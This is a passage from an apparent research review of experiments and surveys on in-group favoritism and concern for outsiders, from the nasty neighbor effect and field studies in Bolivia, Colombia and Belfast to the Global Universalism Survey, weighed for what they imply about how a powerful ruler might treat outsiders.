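Most of these experiments treat foreigners as a single group. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues had 6,182 people divide real money between themselves and recipients from each of 25 countries, including their own. For each recipient, participants answered six questions, choosing one of nine possible divisions each time. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each participant valued the recipient's earnings.

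People were more generous toward nations they saw as similar to their own and less generous toward those their own had been in conflict with. Participants from richer countries gave more to people from poorer ones. The University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026), a press release on the study, adds that recipients from Ghana and Kenya received the most and those from the United States and China the least.

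So people don't give all outsiders the same weight. Need seems to counteract favoritism, which gives some reason to hope that a very rich ruler would share with the poor. Conflict strengthens favoritism, and rulers tend to have more enemies than the average participant. But these results are correlations between pairs of countries, and recipients from Ghana differ from recipients from China in many ways besides wealth.

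### The nasty neighbor effect

In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people compete more fiercely with insiders than with outsiders. They had expected the opposite, as would follow if people care more about insiders.

Their main study used a contest between an attacker and a defender, each with 10 units. Both secretly decide how many units to spend, and they lose whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, he takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise the defender keeps it. Suppose the attacker spends 4 and the defender 3. The attacker keeps his remaining 6 units and takes the defender's remaining 7, so he ends up with 13 and the defender with nothing. If the defender had also spent 4, each would have finished with 6. Their combined total would have been highest, at 20 units, if neither had spent anything.

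The participants, 12,863 people in 51 countries, played both attacker and defender against one compatriot, 25 foreigners and one stranger. They spent 0.35 units more on attacking compatriots than on attacking others, and 0.28 more on defending against compatriots. The effect went in the same direction in every country. People also spent less against opponents from more distant or more culturally different countries.

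The result partly held outside national groups. In Nairobi, 552 people from four ethnic communities spent more on defense against members of their own community than against others, but not significantly more on attack. A history of violence between the two communities, as between the Luo and Kikuyu, made no difference. In an experiment with artificial groups, British participants could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Among people who had earned less than they had, they were harsher on insiders than on outsiders with similar earnings, but among people who had earned more, they were harsher on outsiders.

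The effect coexists with favoritism. In another of the studies, British participants trusted compatriots more in a trust game but also attacked them more in the contest, and the two tendencies were unrelated. A person can be generous with compatriots and still compete aggressively against them.

The nasty neighbor effect is named after a pattern in several animal species, which fight neighbors harder than strangers. Romano, Gross and De Dreu suggest that it occurs in humans because people see those around them as rivals for status and scarce resources. In a British sample, the effect was no longer statistically detectable once they accounted for how much people felt they competed with compatriots and with foreigners for resources. This explanation fits models in which relatives live close together, since neighbors who help each other also compete for the same space, but it fits the war account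 badly, because groups whose members fight each other harder than they fight outsiders should lose wars.

People can spend more in a contest without wishing their opponent harm. The attacker profits if he wins, so even someone who gives no weight to other people's welfare will attack, and how much he should spend depends on what he expects the defender to do. Participants were also no more likely to spend anything against a compatriot than against others, so the effect is in how much people spend once they have decided to compete. And when participants could choose whether to compete with someone from their own political side or the other, Romano, Gross and De Dreu found neither nastiness nor favoritism. Still, someone who regards insiders as rivals may treat them harshly.

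### Do a third of people favor outsiders?

Romano, Gross and De Dreu also reanalyzed the 42-nation data, sorting people by whom they had given more to. They classed 48% as favoring compatriots, 32% as favoring foreigners and strangers, and 20% as treating both alike. They call the 32% nasty neighbors too, although giving a compatriot half a unit less than a foreigner is much milder than attacking him.

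Some of this split must be noise. Each person's score compares the average of four gifts to compatriots with the average of eight gifts to other people, and any difference places them on one side. Someone with no bias might give 4 units eleven times and, for no particular reason, 5 units once. She would count as favoring her ingroup if the 5 units went to a compatriot, and as favoring outsiders if they went to anyone else.

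Noise alone could make some people appear to favor outsiders. If nobody had any bias and 20% still came out even, chance would put about 40% on each side. If everyone instead had the same true bias of 0.29 units, and scores varied around it with a standard deviation of 1.25 only because people are inconsistent, a bell curve with 20% ties would put about 49% on the side of compatriots and 31% on the side of outsiders. That is almost exactly the observed split. To produce that much variation, people would have to be inconsistent by about 2 units from one decision to the next, which is plausible on a scale of 0 to 10.

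The same curve would fit just as well if the differences between people were real, so we can't tell from the split alone how many people are biased. Comparing each person's public and private choices could settle this, because a stable preference, unlike noise, should show up in both. Some of the variation is probably real, since the participants in the 20-country experiment who clearly discriminated were those who asked to know the other player's group. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a third of humanity prefers foreigners, or that only half is biased toward compatriots.

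The 25-nation study suggests a more widespread bias: almost 90% of participants shared more with compatriots than with people from other countries, according to the university's press release. If most people have a small bias, six questions per nationality will detect it in more of them than a single gift would, because they measure it more precisely. Asking about 25 nationalities by name may also have made people think harder about nationality than they usually do.

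The 20% who treated everyone alike could include people who kept all 10 units every time as well as people who gave everyone 5, so their impartiality is not necessarily admirable.

### Small stakes and online panels

Most participants in the 42-nation experiment played for imaginary money. Romano and colleagues checked whether this mattered by randomly paying some of the participants in Brazil, India and Poland according to their choices. Payment made no significant difference to how much people gave or how much they favored compatriots. The contest, eye-tracking and 25-nation studies used real money, so the general finding that people treat insiders and outsiders differently doesn't depend on hypothetical choices.

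But stakes in real money can still be small. In the paid version, ten units were worth 25 minutes' wages, and only one of the 12 decisions counted toward payment. None of these experiments shows what people would do if helping an outsider cost them a month's income.

The samples are also a problem. Romano and colleagues recruited from commercial online panels and balanced the samples by age, gender and income, but people who answer online surveys differ from their neighbors in other ways. Only 24% of the Pakistani participants were women, and the average Kenyan participant was 30. Favoritism was weaker among educated people, so if panels in poorer countries attract the more educated, the results may understate favoritism there. Participants in the eye-tracking study were younger still, averaging 26, and received their instructions in English everywhere.

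Participants in all the large experiments also dealt with both insiders and outsiders, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently. Dorrough and colleagues found some evidence of this among 168 people, mostly students, in the German cities of Bonn and Erfurt. They played ten rounds with people from their own city and ten with people from the other city, in either order. They showed no favoritism in the first round. It emerged mainly after they switched groups, when they had both in mind. However, Romano and colleagues note that earlier research found similar favoritism whether each participant met one group or both.

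The low stakes in these experiments are only a limited drawback for the question about rulers, because a very rich ruler could also help others at little cost to himself. In the 42-nation experiment, people who could help cheaply gave outsiders nearly as much as they gave compatriots. A more serious difference is that the experimenters presented each participant with a recipient and asked for a decision, whereas a ruler may never be asked to decide about people he has not thought of.

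## Small-scale societies, conflict zones and children

Most people in the large experiments lived under working governments, had been to school and answered questions on a screen. If those conditions created favoritism, it should be weaker in villages that have little contact with the state and in children too young to know what a nation is. Researchers have therefore run money games in farming and fishing communities, knocked on doors in Belfast during riots, and observed which strangers babies prefer.

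### Punishing on behalf of one's own clan

*Beware of the Others?* (2006), by Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr, reports one of the best-known field experiments, run in Papua New Guinea with two clans, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, that were not hostile to each other. A dictator received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and could give any part of it to a recipient who had nothing. A third player, the punisher, had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on a fine. Each kina spent took 3 from the dictator. If the dictator kept everything and the punisher spent 2, the dictator ended with 4 kina, the recipient with nothing and the punisher with 3.

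Players knew one another's clans but not their names. The punisher gained no money by fining anyone, so a fine showed how much the punisher cared about that particular act of selfishness:

| Who belonged to the punisher's clan | Fines for stingy dictators |
|---|---|
| Recipient only | Highest |
| Dictator and recipient | High |
| Dictator only | Much lower |
| Neither | Much lower |

Punishment depended most on the victim's clan. Punishers defended members of their own clan against both insiders and outsiders, though they were somewhat more lenient toward insiders. But they fined stingy dictators in all four combinations of the dictator's and recipient's clans, and dictators gave something to recipients from the other clan, so the sharing norm also applied between clans.

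Fear of fines explains much of that sharing. Bernhard and colleagues asked dictators what punishment they expected, then estimated how much they would have given if they had expected none. That amount was 57% of the average gift within a clan, but only 20% between clans. The estimate depends on a statistical extrapolation, but it is discouraging for the question about rulers, since nobody can fine a secure ruler.

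*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports that later experiments with the same design have mostly found the harshest punishment when an outsider cheats an insider. In several bargaining and gift-giving games, however, people punished insiders more than outsiders for the same bad behaviour. The replicated finding is that people protect insiders who are victims in the original game, not that they are generally lenient toward insiders who do wrong.

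### Generosity and need in Bolivia and Colombia

The Papua New Guinea experiment compared only two clans. *Risk buffering and resource access shape valuation of out-group strangers* (Pisor and Gurven, 2016) looked for individual differences among 150 adults from three farming populations in lowland Bolivia: the Tsimane', the Mosetén and a mixed community of settlers called Interculturales. Each participant saw photographs of six strangers, three from their own ethnic or religious group and three from another. They divided 21 bolivianos, a third of a day's wage, among the strangers and themselves.

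Participants gave away 74% of the money. The average insider got 2.94 bolivianos and the average outsider 2.20, or 75% as much, compared with about 93% for foreigners relative to compatriots in the 42-nation experiment. The layout of the game probably raised the giving. Pisor and Ross (2022), in *Distinguishing Intergroup and Long-Distance Relationships*, explain that three coins already lay on every photograph and three in front of the participant, so participants who did nothing would have treated all seven people, themselves included, equally. On average, insiders kept almost all of their three coins, so nearly all of what participants added to their own pile came from the outsiders.

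Still, 82% of participants gave outsiders something, and some gave much more than others. People gave outsiders an average of 0.21 bolivianos more for each additional place they had lived. Those who had recently been ill gave outsiders 0.90 bolivianos less, but gave insiders no less. Those who felt poorer than their neighbors gave outsiders slightly more, though this link was statistically weak. Pisor and Gurven suggest that people are generous to outsiders who might later give them access to things they can't get at home. Participants could have their names passed on to the recipients, so a gift could start a friendship.

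The Tsimane' were much less likely than the other two populations to give outsiders anything. They are also the poorest of the three, have few roads, and often report discrimination in the towns. *Preferences and constraints* reports that they were 60% less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they saw as having good access to markets. This could reflect resentment or a judgment that such people don't need the money.

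Need also seems to matter in Colombia. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, studied two rural communities, one coastal and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside Emberá, an Indigenous people. They showed each participant photographs of nearly every adult in the community and ran three games with real money. Ninety-three people on the coast and 137 inland completed them.

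In the giving game, participants could keep coins or put them on anyone's photograph. In the taking game, a 500-peso coin already lay on each photograph, and participants could take it. In the third game, they could spend 1,000 pesos to destroy 4,000 of someone else's. The games distinguish between helping insiders, exploiting outsiders, and harming outsiders out of malice.

In the giving game, both ethnic groups favored their own members in both communities. In the taking game, both groups inland took more from the other group than from their own. On the coast, the Emberá did too, but most Afrocolombians took less from the Emberá than from one another. Once Ross and Pisor accounted for wealth, hunger, kinship and other characteristics, coastal Afrocolombians treated the two groups about the same. Few people in either community paid to destroy anyone's money, and those who did showed no clear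 ethnic pattern in their targets.

Participants in both places said you should take from people who can afford it and leave money for people who need it. In both, Afrocolombian households had on average about 3.7 times the wealth of Emberá households. But the coastal Emberá lived beside a landfill and were visibly poor. Inland, a larger and better-off Emberá community lived nearby on its own reserve, and many Afrocolombians assumed that their Emberá neighbors were doing just as well. Inland Emberá participants complained that "you are hungry and ask for a favour and they do nothing".

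Ross and Pisor therefore attribute the favoritism mainly to mistaken beliefs about need. That is plausible, but other explanations are hard to rule out with two communities. Ethnic groups in the inland district are also closer in size, which could make each seem more of a threat to the other. The evidence about what inland Afrocolombians believed came from informal conversations rather than from measuring each person's beliefs.

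Results like these also depend on how researchers measure preferences. In 2017 Pisor returned to two of the Bolivian populations and had 125 people choose between hypothetical friends described on cards. They preferred friends of their own ethnicity and religion. But among the 63 people who had also played the earlier money game, preferences in one task did not predict preferences in the other. Many participants didn't know the ethnicity of their real friends in distant places, and guessed when Pisor asked. Listing traits on a card can make people pay attention to a group boundary they otherwise ignore.

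### Sharing with distant believers

Religion can create an ingroup much larger than any village. In a 2016 study, Purzycki and colleagues tested whether religion widens generosity among 591 people in eight communities, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and villagers in Fiji and Vanuatu. Each player divided 30 coins between two cups. In one version, one cup was for the player and the other for a stranger of the same religion who lived far away. In another, one cup was for a local believer and the other for a distant one.

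For each coin, the player silently picked a cup and rolled a die with two colors. If one color came up, the coin went into the chosen cup, and if the other came up, it went into the opposite cup. Nobody could catch a player cheating, because the choice was in the player's head. But honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so a consistent shortfall in the distant believer's cup would show that people were cheating. The more players thought of their god as knowing people's thoughts and punishing wrongdoing, the more coins distant believers received.

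Lang and colleagues extended the study in 2019 to 2,228 people in 15 societies, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage laborers. They again found that belief in a watchful, punishing god was associated with less favoritism toward locals. It was also associated with larger gifts to distant people who shared the player's religion when players could divide the money openly. The belief did not reliably benefit people of other religions, for whom results varied from place to place. Both studies show only correlations because belief can't be randomly assigned, and people who believe in punishing gods may differ in other ways too.

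### Belfast before, during and after the riots

The war account of favoritism implies that conflict should make people kinder to their own side and harsher to the other. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, could test this because they happened to have measured donations in two Belfast neighborhoods in May 2012. That December, the city council voted to fly the British flag over city hall on only 18 days a year, and months of riots between Protestants, Catholics and the police followed. Silva and Mace returned in January 2013, during the violence, and again that May and June.

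Across the three visits, 228 residents answered a questionnaire and received five £1 coins for their time. The interviewer then held out a collection box for a nearby Catholic school, a nearby Protestant school or the charity Save the Children, chosen at random. Residents didn't know that the box was part of an experiment, so they had less reason to try to impress the researchers than players in a game do.

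People became less generous to everyone, giving £1.03 less on average during the riots than before. The largest estimated fall, £1.23, was in gifts to their own side's school, which is the opposite of what the war account implies. After the riots, gifts to that school rose by £1.04. Gifts to the other side's school rose by 44p, too little to distinguish from chance.

The estimates are rough because only 49 people took part before the riots, or about 16 for each box. The change in gifts to the own-side school could be anything from a fall of £2.58 to a small rise. In the two weeks when the interviewers kept count, they got a completed questionnaire at 8% of the doors they tried. Silva and Mace also compared residents with one another and found a pattern closer to what one might expect. Those who reported more threats and attacks from the other side gave less to its school, but no less to their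 own school or to the charity. Their earlier study in Belfast, which also counted how many "lost" letters people posted on, similarly found that exposure to conflict went with less help for outsiders and no more for insiders. Income and social status predicted generosity better than conflict did.

Studies elsewhere have found that war does bring insiders together. Hruschka and Henrich describe experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people who had lived through war, especially between the ages of about 7 and 20, shared more equally with insiders but treated outsiders no differently. Silva and Mace object that the groups in this research were often not the ones that had fought. For example, children's "insiders" were classmates and their "outsiders" were pupils at another school. In Burundi, victims of violence were more altruistic toward their neighbors, but so were victims of drought,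 which suggests that shared hardship may matter as much as having an enemy.

These results may be compatible, because the studies in Georgia and Sierra Leone took place after the fighting, while Silva and Mace tested people during a conflict. But none of the studies found the double effect that the war account requires. The Belfast boxes also gave residents no way to harm the other side.

### Why some societies favor insiders more

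In 2013, Hruschka and Henrich compared the main explanations for differences between societies and favored one based on insecurity. When courts are unreliable and no government pays for sickness or a failed harvest, people depend on relatives and friends, so it makes sense to put them first. Working institutions make it less risky to deal with strangers.

Comparing countries can't easily show that bad government leads people to favor relatives, since favoring relatives might itself make government worse. Hruschka and Henrich therefore borrowed a method from economics. European colonists settled in large numbers and set up lasting institutions where they were likely to survive, while in deadlier places they mostly extracted wealth. The death rates of early settlers can therefore stand in for the quality of government today, and they aren't caused by how people now treat their relatives. The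 results supported the insecurity explanation, assuming that settler deaths didn't affect favoritism in some other way.

Later studies have supported it less well. Weak government was associated with stronger favoritism in the 20-country experiment but not in the 42-nation one, where differences between nations were small. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Hruschka and Henrich mostly studied people putting family, friends and neighbors ahead of strangers. Good courts might lead someone to trust a stranger from the next city without changing how she feels about foreigners.

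By 2013 there was already evidence against the disease explanation, which holds that people avoid outsiders and cling to insiders where strangers are likely to carry infections. Hruschka and Henrich found that insecurity explained differences between countries better than disease did. An apparent link across US states between disease and putting one's group first came entirely from differences between Black and white Americans. Neither of the later multi-country experiments supported the disease explanation.

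Markets and world religions might instead teach people rules for dealing with strangers. In two projects covering 24 societies from Siberia to New Guinea, people in communities that bought and sold more of their food split money more evenly with anonymous partners, even when nobody could punish them. Followers of world religions also made larger offers. The work of Purzycki and Lang supports a narrower version of the religious explanation, in which religion promotes fairness mainly toward fellow believers. The market explanation had little support in Bolivia, where household income had no significant effect on gifts to outsiders, and Tsimane' who owned more market goods gave outsiders less. But the two kinds of game involve different tasks, since treating an anonymous person fairly is not the same as choosing between visible members of one's own group and another group.

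Hruschka and Henrich also considered whether contact with the wider world broadens people's sense of "we". In earlier research, people with more exposure to global media contributed more to a shared international pot. The Bolivian results also suggest this effect, since people who had lived in more places gave more to outsiders, but people who like outsiders may also be more likely to move.

### Babies, toddlers and colored shirts

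Some preferences appear before children can have learned much about groups. In 2007 Katherine Kinzler, Emmanuel Dupoux and Elizabeth Spelke showed American babies of five to six months films of two people, one speaking English and the other a foreign language. When the two appeared side by side in silence, the babies looked longer at the English speaker. In another experiment, ten-month-olds in the United States and France watched an English speaker and a French speaker each hold out a toy. Real toys then appeared in front of the babies, as if from the screen, and the babies more often took the one offered by the speaker of their own language.

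A baby who reaches for a toy from someone whose speech sounds familiar may just find that speech reassuring, or expect to learn more from someone it can understand, and its choice deprives no one. Behavior closer to favoritism comes later. Kinzler and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-olds who could give an object to one of two people tended to choose the speaker of their own language. Hruschka and Henrich cite research in which children learned more readily from people who shared their dialect or dress, and in which a person's accent mattered more to them than race.

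Minimal-group experiments show that young children favor their own group even when membership is arbitrary. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) randomly gave five-year-olds shirts of one of two colors. The children liked unfamiliar children in their own color better, gave them more and expected them to behave better. Richter, Over and Dunham (2016) found that three- and four-year-olds also liked their own color group better.

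The infant evidence is less secure. Infant studies tend to be small, and a famous finding that babies prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones, based on which they reached for, has failed a large replication. When the ManyBabies consortium repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories in 2024, about half of the babies chose the helpful character, as they would by chance. The experiment was about helping, not groups, so it doesn't refute the language results, but it is a reason to test them in a similarly large study.

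Young children's favoritism doesn't extend to excusing wrongdoers in their own group, either. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* cites an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds punished wrongdoers from their own group more harshly than outsiders. Older children did not show this difference. Hruschka and Henrich describe research on people from age 3 to adulthood in six societies, from foragers in the Congo to residents of Los Angeles, which found that children's social behavior develops differently from one society to another. Young children in many places seem ready to sort people into groups, but how they act on this depends a good deal on where they live.

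### Trade, marriage and alliance

The fieldwork best supports the meaning of "universal" that concerns capacities, out of the three. Not every individual shows favoritism. Even in inland Colombia, a substantial share of Afrocolombians took less from the Emberá than from their own group. The claim about averages holds in part, because every population described here favored insiders in some way. But coastal Afrocolombians did so in one game and not in another, so a society's average depends on what people are deciding and whom they believe to be in need.

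Ethnographers have also recorded many peaceful dealings between groups, which are strong evidence that hostility to outsiders is not fixed. The San of southern Africa traded with other ethnic groups for pottery, hunting dogs and iron tools. Islanders in the Massim region, off New Guinea, sailed to visit exchange partners who spoke other languages, and during droughts they could turn to partners on islands with more food. The Tsimane', who were very wary of outsiders in Pisor and Gurven's game, were once well known as salt traders but withdrew from contact after outsiders took advantage of them.

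People have often built such ties to prevent fighting. Ross and Pisor cite research indicating that marriages between European royal families made wars less frequent, and that old trading ports with mixed populations were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other places. Hostility can also take work to produce. Hruschka and Henrich note that rituals that dehumanize another group can quickly turn allies into enemies among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, and such rituals would hardly be needed if people hated all outsiders by nature.

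A few long-lasting cases of peaceful exchange are enough to refute the claim that hostility between groups is fixed, but they don't show that conflict is rare. Researchers who study war or trade look for cases of it, so neither literature gives a fair estimate of how often groups get along.

They are weaker evidence of concern. A trader who values a foreign partner only for his salt would have no reason to treat him well once the trader had salt of his own. Someone like Ben, who gives outsiders no weight, could be an excellent trading partner. A ruler who needed nothing from outsiders would lack the motive that Pisor and Gurven propose for generosity in Bolivia. The coastal Afrocolombians are a more hopeful example, because they spared people who were poorer and posed no threat. But inland, people with the same rule about need did not apply it to hungry neighbors they believed were well off.

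## Population surveys of altruism toward strangers and foreigners

To learn how common concern for outsiders is, researchers have to question people chosen at random, because the villages that anthropologists visit and the people who join online panels are not a fair sample of humanity. Cappelen et al. did this in the Global Universalism Survey, part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll. The survey measured universalism, the degree to which someone's altruism does not depend on who the other person is. Interviewers questioned 63,788 people in 60 countries that hold 85% of the world's population, in person in India and Pakistan and by phone elsewhere.

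### Dividing $1,000 between two other people

The interviewers asked people to imagine they had earned $1,000 and had to divide it all between two other people with the same standard of living. Outside the United States, the amount was in local currency and reflected national income. One recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's own country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbor, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five questions, then a final one that paired a random compatriot with a random person from anywhere in the world. The universalism score is the percentage given to the more distant person, so 50 means an equal split and 0 means the closer person gets everything.

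The split shows how much weight a person gives one recipient relative to the other. Suppose each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more of them, so that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount. A person who gives the insider weight *α*ᵢ and the stranger weight *α*ₛ will then give the insider a share of

*α*ᵢ / (*α*ᵢ + *α*ₛ)

The score measures how evenly people spread their concern, not how much concern they have. Ada, whose weights are 0.5 for her neighbor and 0.1 for the foreigner, would give the neighbor 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, of the money. Someone with weights of 0.005 and 0.001 would split it the same way, but would give up almost none of their own money for either person. Dina, with a weight of 0.1 for each, would split the money equally and count as a perfect universalist, although she values the foreigner no more than Ada does.

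### How people split the money

On average, insiders got 63.4%, about 1.7 times as much as the stranger. People favored relatives the most in 55 of the 60 countries. Friends usually came next, followed by neighbors, people of the same ethnicity and people of the same religion. Relatives got about 22% more than fellow believers. If the other three groups were evenly spaced between them, a relative got roughly $680 and a fellow believer $560. A compatriot got about $625 when the alternative was someone from anywhere in the world. People therefore favored an unknown compatriot over a foreigner about as much as they favored a neighbor over an unknown compatriot.

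People varied widely around these averages. About 26% split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the more distant person at most a fifth overall. Only 6% always gave the insider everything, as Ben and Carl would. This is some of the best evidence that nearly everyone has at least a little concern for outsiders, because it comes from random samples of most of humanity. But the money was imaginary and participants couldn't keep it, so it was easy to be generous, and some may have wanted to sound fair to the interviewer. Someone who cared about neither recipient would also have no reason to avoid an equal split.

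The answers are somewhat related to behavior. In earlier American research that Cappelen et al. cite, people made similar choices with real money, and universalists gave less to local charities and more to national and international ones. In the global survey, people who split equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave insiders everything. This difference is modest, but helping a stranger also depends on a person's overall altruism, which the score doesn't measure.

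In 11% of the choices, the insider got less than half. Cappelen et al. suspected that many of these answers were backwards because respondents were confused or interviewers wrote down the wrong number. They checked this against the question about helping strangers. Among people who gave the stranger half or less, those who gave more were more likely to have helped a stranger, as expected, but the pattern reversed among people who gave more than half. They therefore flipped the answers of the 6.8% of respondents who consistently favored the more distant person. Most of their results hardly change without this correction, but it probably misclassified some people who really do prefer outsiders as favoring insiders.

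### Favoritism as a moral view

To test whether people favor insiders even though they think it wrong, Cappelen et al. asked a random half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The insider's share was only 0.6 percentage points lower than among the other respondents. Telling some of those in the first half to also assume that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference. VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, a summary of the research, concludes that most of the variation in universalism reflects disagreement about what is right.

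This matters for arguments about extrapolated volition. A ruler with time to reflect might give up favoritism if it were a lapse from people's principles, but if he considers it a duty to put his own people first, reflection could leave it in place or even strengthen it. The test isn't conclusive, because respondents had nothing to gain from either wording and may have given what they considered the right answer both times. Views given over the phone also might not survive years of thought.

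### Differences between countries

Respondents in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person about 26% on average, while Ethiopians gave 46%. Universalism was generally high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and low in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. Western Europeans were more even-handed between compatriots and foreigners than between people at home, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East showed the opposite pattern. Within a country, people's impartiality at home only weakly predicts how they treat foreigners (a correlation of .32).

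A high national average doesn't guarantee peace between groups. The interviewers called Ethiopians in December 2020, a month after civil war broke out in the northern region of Tigray.

Average universalism was slightly lower in richer countries (a correlation of −.24), although many psychologists had expected these countries to be unusually universalist. The correlation came entirely from choices between one compatriot and another. National income made no difference to choices between compatriots and foreigners.

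Cappelen et al. also tested two theories about history. The first is that people whose ancestors farmed and traded within large extended families learned to put relatives first, and that the Western Church weakened this habit in Christian Europe by breaking up those families. The second is that irrigation may have taught people to concentrate on their own group, because farmers who grow rice in flooded fields need neighbors to help build and maintain the canals, while those who rely on rain can manage mostly alone. The data fit both theories. Among countries with similar incomes, universalism was lower where ancestral kinship ties were tighter (−.42), cousin marriage was more common (−.44) and ancestors had relied more on irrigation (−.38), and higher where more people were Christian (.55).

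These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Neighboring countries share much of their history, so 60 countries amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. These traits also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters, if any does.

### Age, sex and education

Differences between demographic groups within a country were small. Men gave the more distant person 2.1 percentage points less than women did, and an 80-year-old gave about 4.7 points less than a 20-year-old. Both patterns held in rich and poor countries. Religious people gave 1.2 points less than nonreligious people, and this gap was larger in the West.

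Cappelen et al. had predicted from Western data that graduates and people in large cities would be more universalist everywhere. Both groups were more universalist in rich Western countries, by about 0.7 points each. In poor and middle-income countries, graduates gave outsiders about 1.4 points less than other people did, and city dwellers gave about half a point less. The hope that an educated, well-traveled ruler would care about a wider range of people therefore relies on a pattern that is weak in rich Western countries and reversed in poor and middle-income ones.

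### Does democracy make people more universalist?

Democratic countries are somewhat more universalist than others with similar incomes (a correlation of .42), although India and Israel, both long-standing democracies, are near the bottom. To test whether democracy causes this difference, Cappelen et al. used two designs that compare people within the same country.

Cappelen et al. first compared generations. Older Spaniards spent their early years under Franco, while younger ones have known only democracy. In Venezuela, older people have spent more of their lives in a democracy than younger people. If democracy widens concern, the young should be more universalist, relative to the old, in Spain than in Venezuela. This comparison removes any fixed difference between the two countries and any effect of age that is the same in both. For each respondent, Cappelen et al. calculated the average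 democracy score, from 0 to 10, over their life. Each extra point was associated with 0.38 points more universalism, so a life in full democracy rather than none would add about 4 points.

The second design compared 2,741 migrants by their country of origin. Two migrants in France, for example, may come from countries with very different governments but now deal with the same French institutions. Migrants from more democratic countries were more universalist, by 0.2 to 0.3 points for each point on the democracy scale.

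Both results are tentative. In the first design, something else may have changed along with democracy, such as schooling or the threat of war, and people who leave a dictatorship may differ from those who stay. The generational result also disappears without the correction for apparent reversals in the answers. Even if the effect is real, it mostly concerns fellow citizens. Among migrants, democracy had no clear link to how they treated foreigners. The 4-point effect is also small compared with the 20-point gap between Ethiopia and China.

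### The radius of trust

Surveys have long asked whether "most people can be trusted", but one respondent may picture her neighbors and another may picture foreigners, so the same "yes" can mean different things. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) call this the radius problem. In *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, they used World Values Survey data from 51 countries to estimate how wide a circle people have in mind. Van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, likewise separates how strongly people trust others from how wide a circle they trust.

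Cappelen et al. used a standard measure of this radius, which subtracts respondents' average trust in three distant groups (people they meet for the first time, people of another religion and foreigners) from their average trust in three close ones (family, neighbors and people they know). A smaller gap means a wider radius. For example, a woman who averages 3.5 out of 4 for the close groups and 2 for the distant ones has a gap of 1.5. Another who averages 2.5 and 2.2 trusts people less overall but has a much wider radius, because her gap is 0.3.

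More universalist countries had a wider radius of trust. The correlation between universalism and the trust gap was −.41, or −.64 among countries with similar incomes. Since people in the two surveys answered different questions at different times, this correlation is a good sign that the $1,000 questions measure something real about a society.

Trust and generosity are different, however. The correlation grows stronger after controlling for income, which implies that the gap in trust is smaller in richer countries even though their people are no more generous to outsiders. This fits the idea that good institutions increase trust in strangers without increasing concern for them.

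### From private giving to government policy

Universalists were more likely to support reducing inequality, admitting immigrants, protecting the global environment and helping poor people abroad, and less likely to want a strong military. The type of universalism mattered. People who were impartial at home were keener to reduce inequality at home, while those who were impartial toward foreigners were keener to help the foreign poor. But the differences were small, at no more than 0.17 points on a four-point scale between people who gave insiders everything and people who split equally. They were about twice as large in the rich West as in other rich countries, and there was little connection at all in poorer ones. (Differences between left and right on moral circle scales are a separate dispute.)

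Even people who split the money equally between strangers mostly wanted their government to put its own poor first. Their average answer was below 2 on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree").

Athias and Ventelou tested this more directly in *The Heart Has Reasons That Reason Cannot Understand*, asking a representative sample in France to divide €40 between a French national and an outsider living there. Respondents first gave the money themselves, then decided how the state should divide it, and finally how the state should divide it if it had to be spent on healthcare. The same people gave the outsider about 10% less when the money came from the state budget, and about 4% less when it was for healthcare. The questions always came in that order, so repetition could explain some of the change.

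A ruler spends a state's resources, so he may do less for outsiders in office than his private kindness to them suggests. But people may favor citizens in these questions because they think a government owes its citizens something. A ruler who regarded the country's wealth as his own might feel no duty to share it with either citizens or outsiders.

### Why the surveys and experiments seem to disagree

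Cappelen et al. describe large differences between countries, while Romano and colleagues report very little variation in the 42-nation experiment. Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are on the same scale. The table compares how people treated compatriots and foreigners, as percentages of the money they had to divide:

| | 42-nation experiment | Global Universalism Survey |
|---|---|---|
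| Choice | Keep money or give it to one partner, who has the same choice | Divide money between two other people |
| Participants | 18,411 members of online panels | 63,788 people from random samples |
| Average advantage for compatriots | 2.9% | 25% |
| Standard deviation between countries | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| Standard deviation divided by average | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Countries differ about equally in both, relative to the average amount of favoritism. The absolute differences are larger in the survey because average favoritism is almost nine times larger there.

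The difference between the tasks explains why. Suppose a woman gives a compatriot's money a weight of 0.3 relative to her own and a foreigner's a weight of 0.18. In the survey, she divides money between them in proportion to those weights, so the compatriot gets 0.3 / 0.48, or 62.5%, which is the actual average. In the experiment, each unit she gives up is worth two to her partner, so if she cares only about the payoffs, she will give only to a partner whose weight is above 0.5. She gives nothing to either partner and looks unbiased. Real participants gave away about 4 of their 10 units, probably in part because they valued fairness or expected their partners to give too, but those motives apply to foreigners as well. Romano and colleagues themselves suggest that asking people to divide resources between an insider and an outsider may reveal more variation than asking them to divide resources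 with one other person.

The researchers also judged the size of the differences between countries against different benchmarks. Romano and colleagues compared them with the differences between individuals, which are much larger in the survey too. A respondent's country explains only 8.4% of the variation in universalism. That is well above the roughly 1% in the experiment, but inconsistent choices may have inflated the differences between individuals there. There was less room for inconsistency in the survey, where half of all answers were exactly equal splits. Another possible reason for the gap is that the survey score also covers relatives, friends and neighbors, toward whom national customs may differ more.

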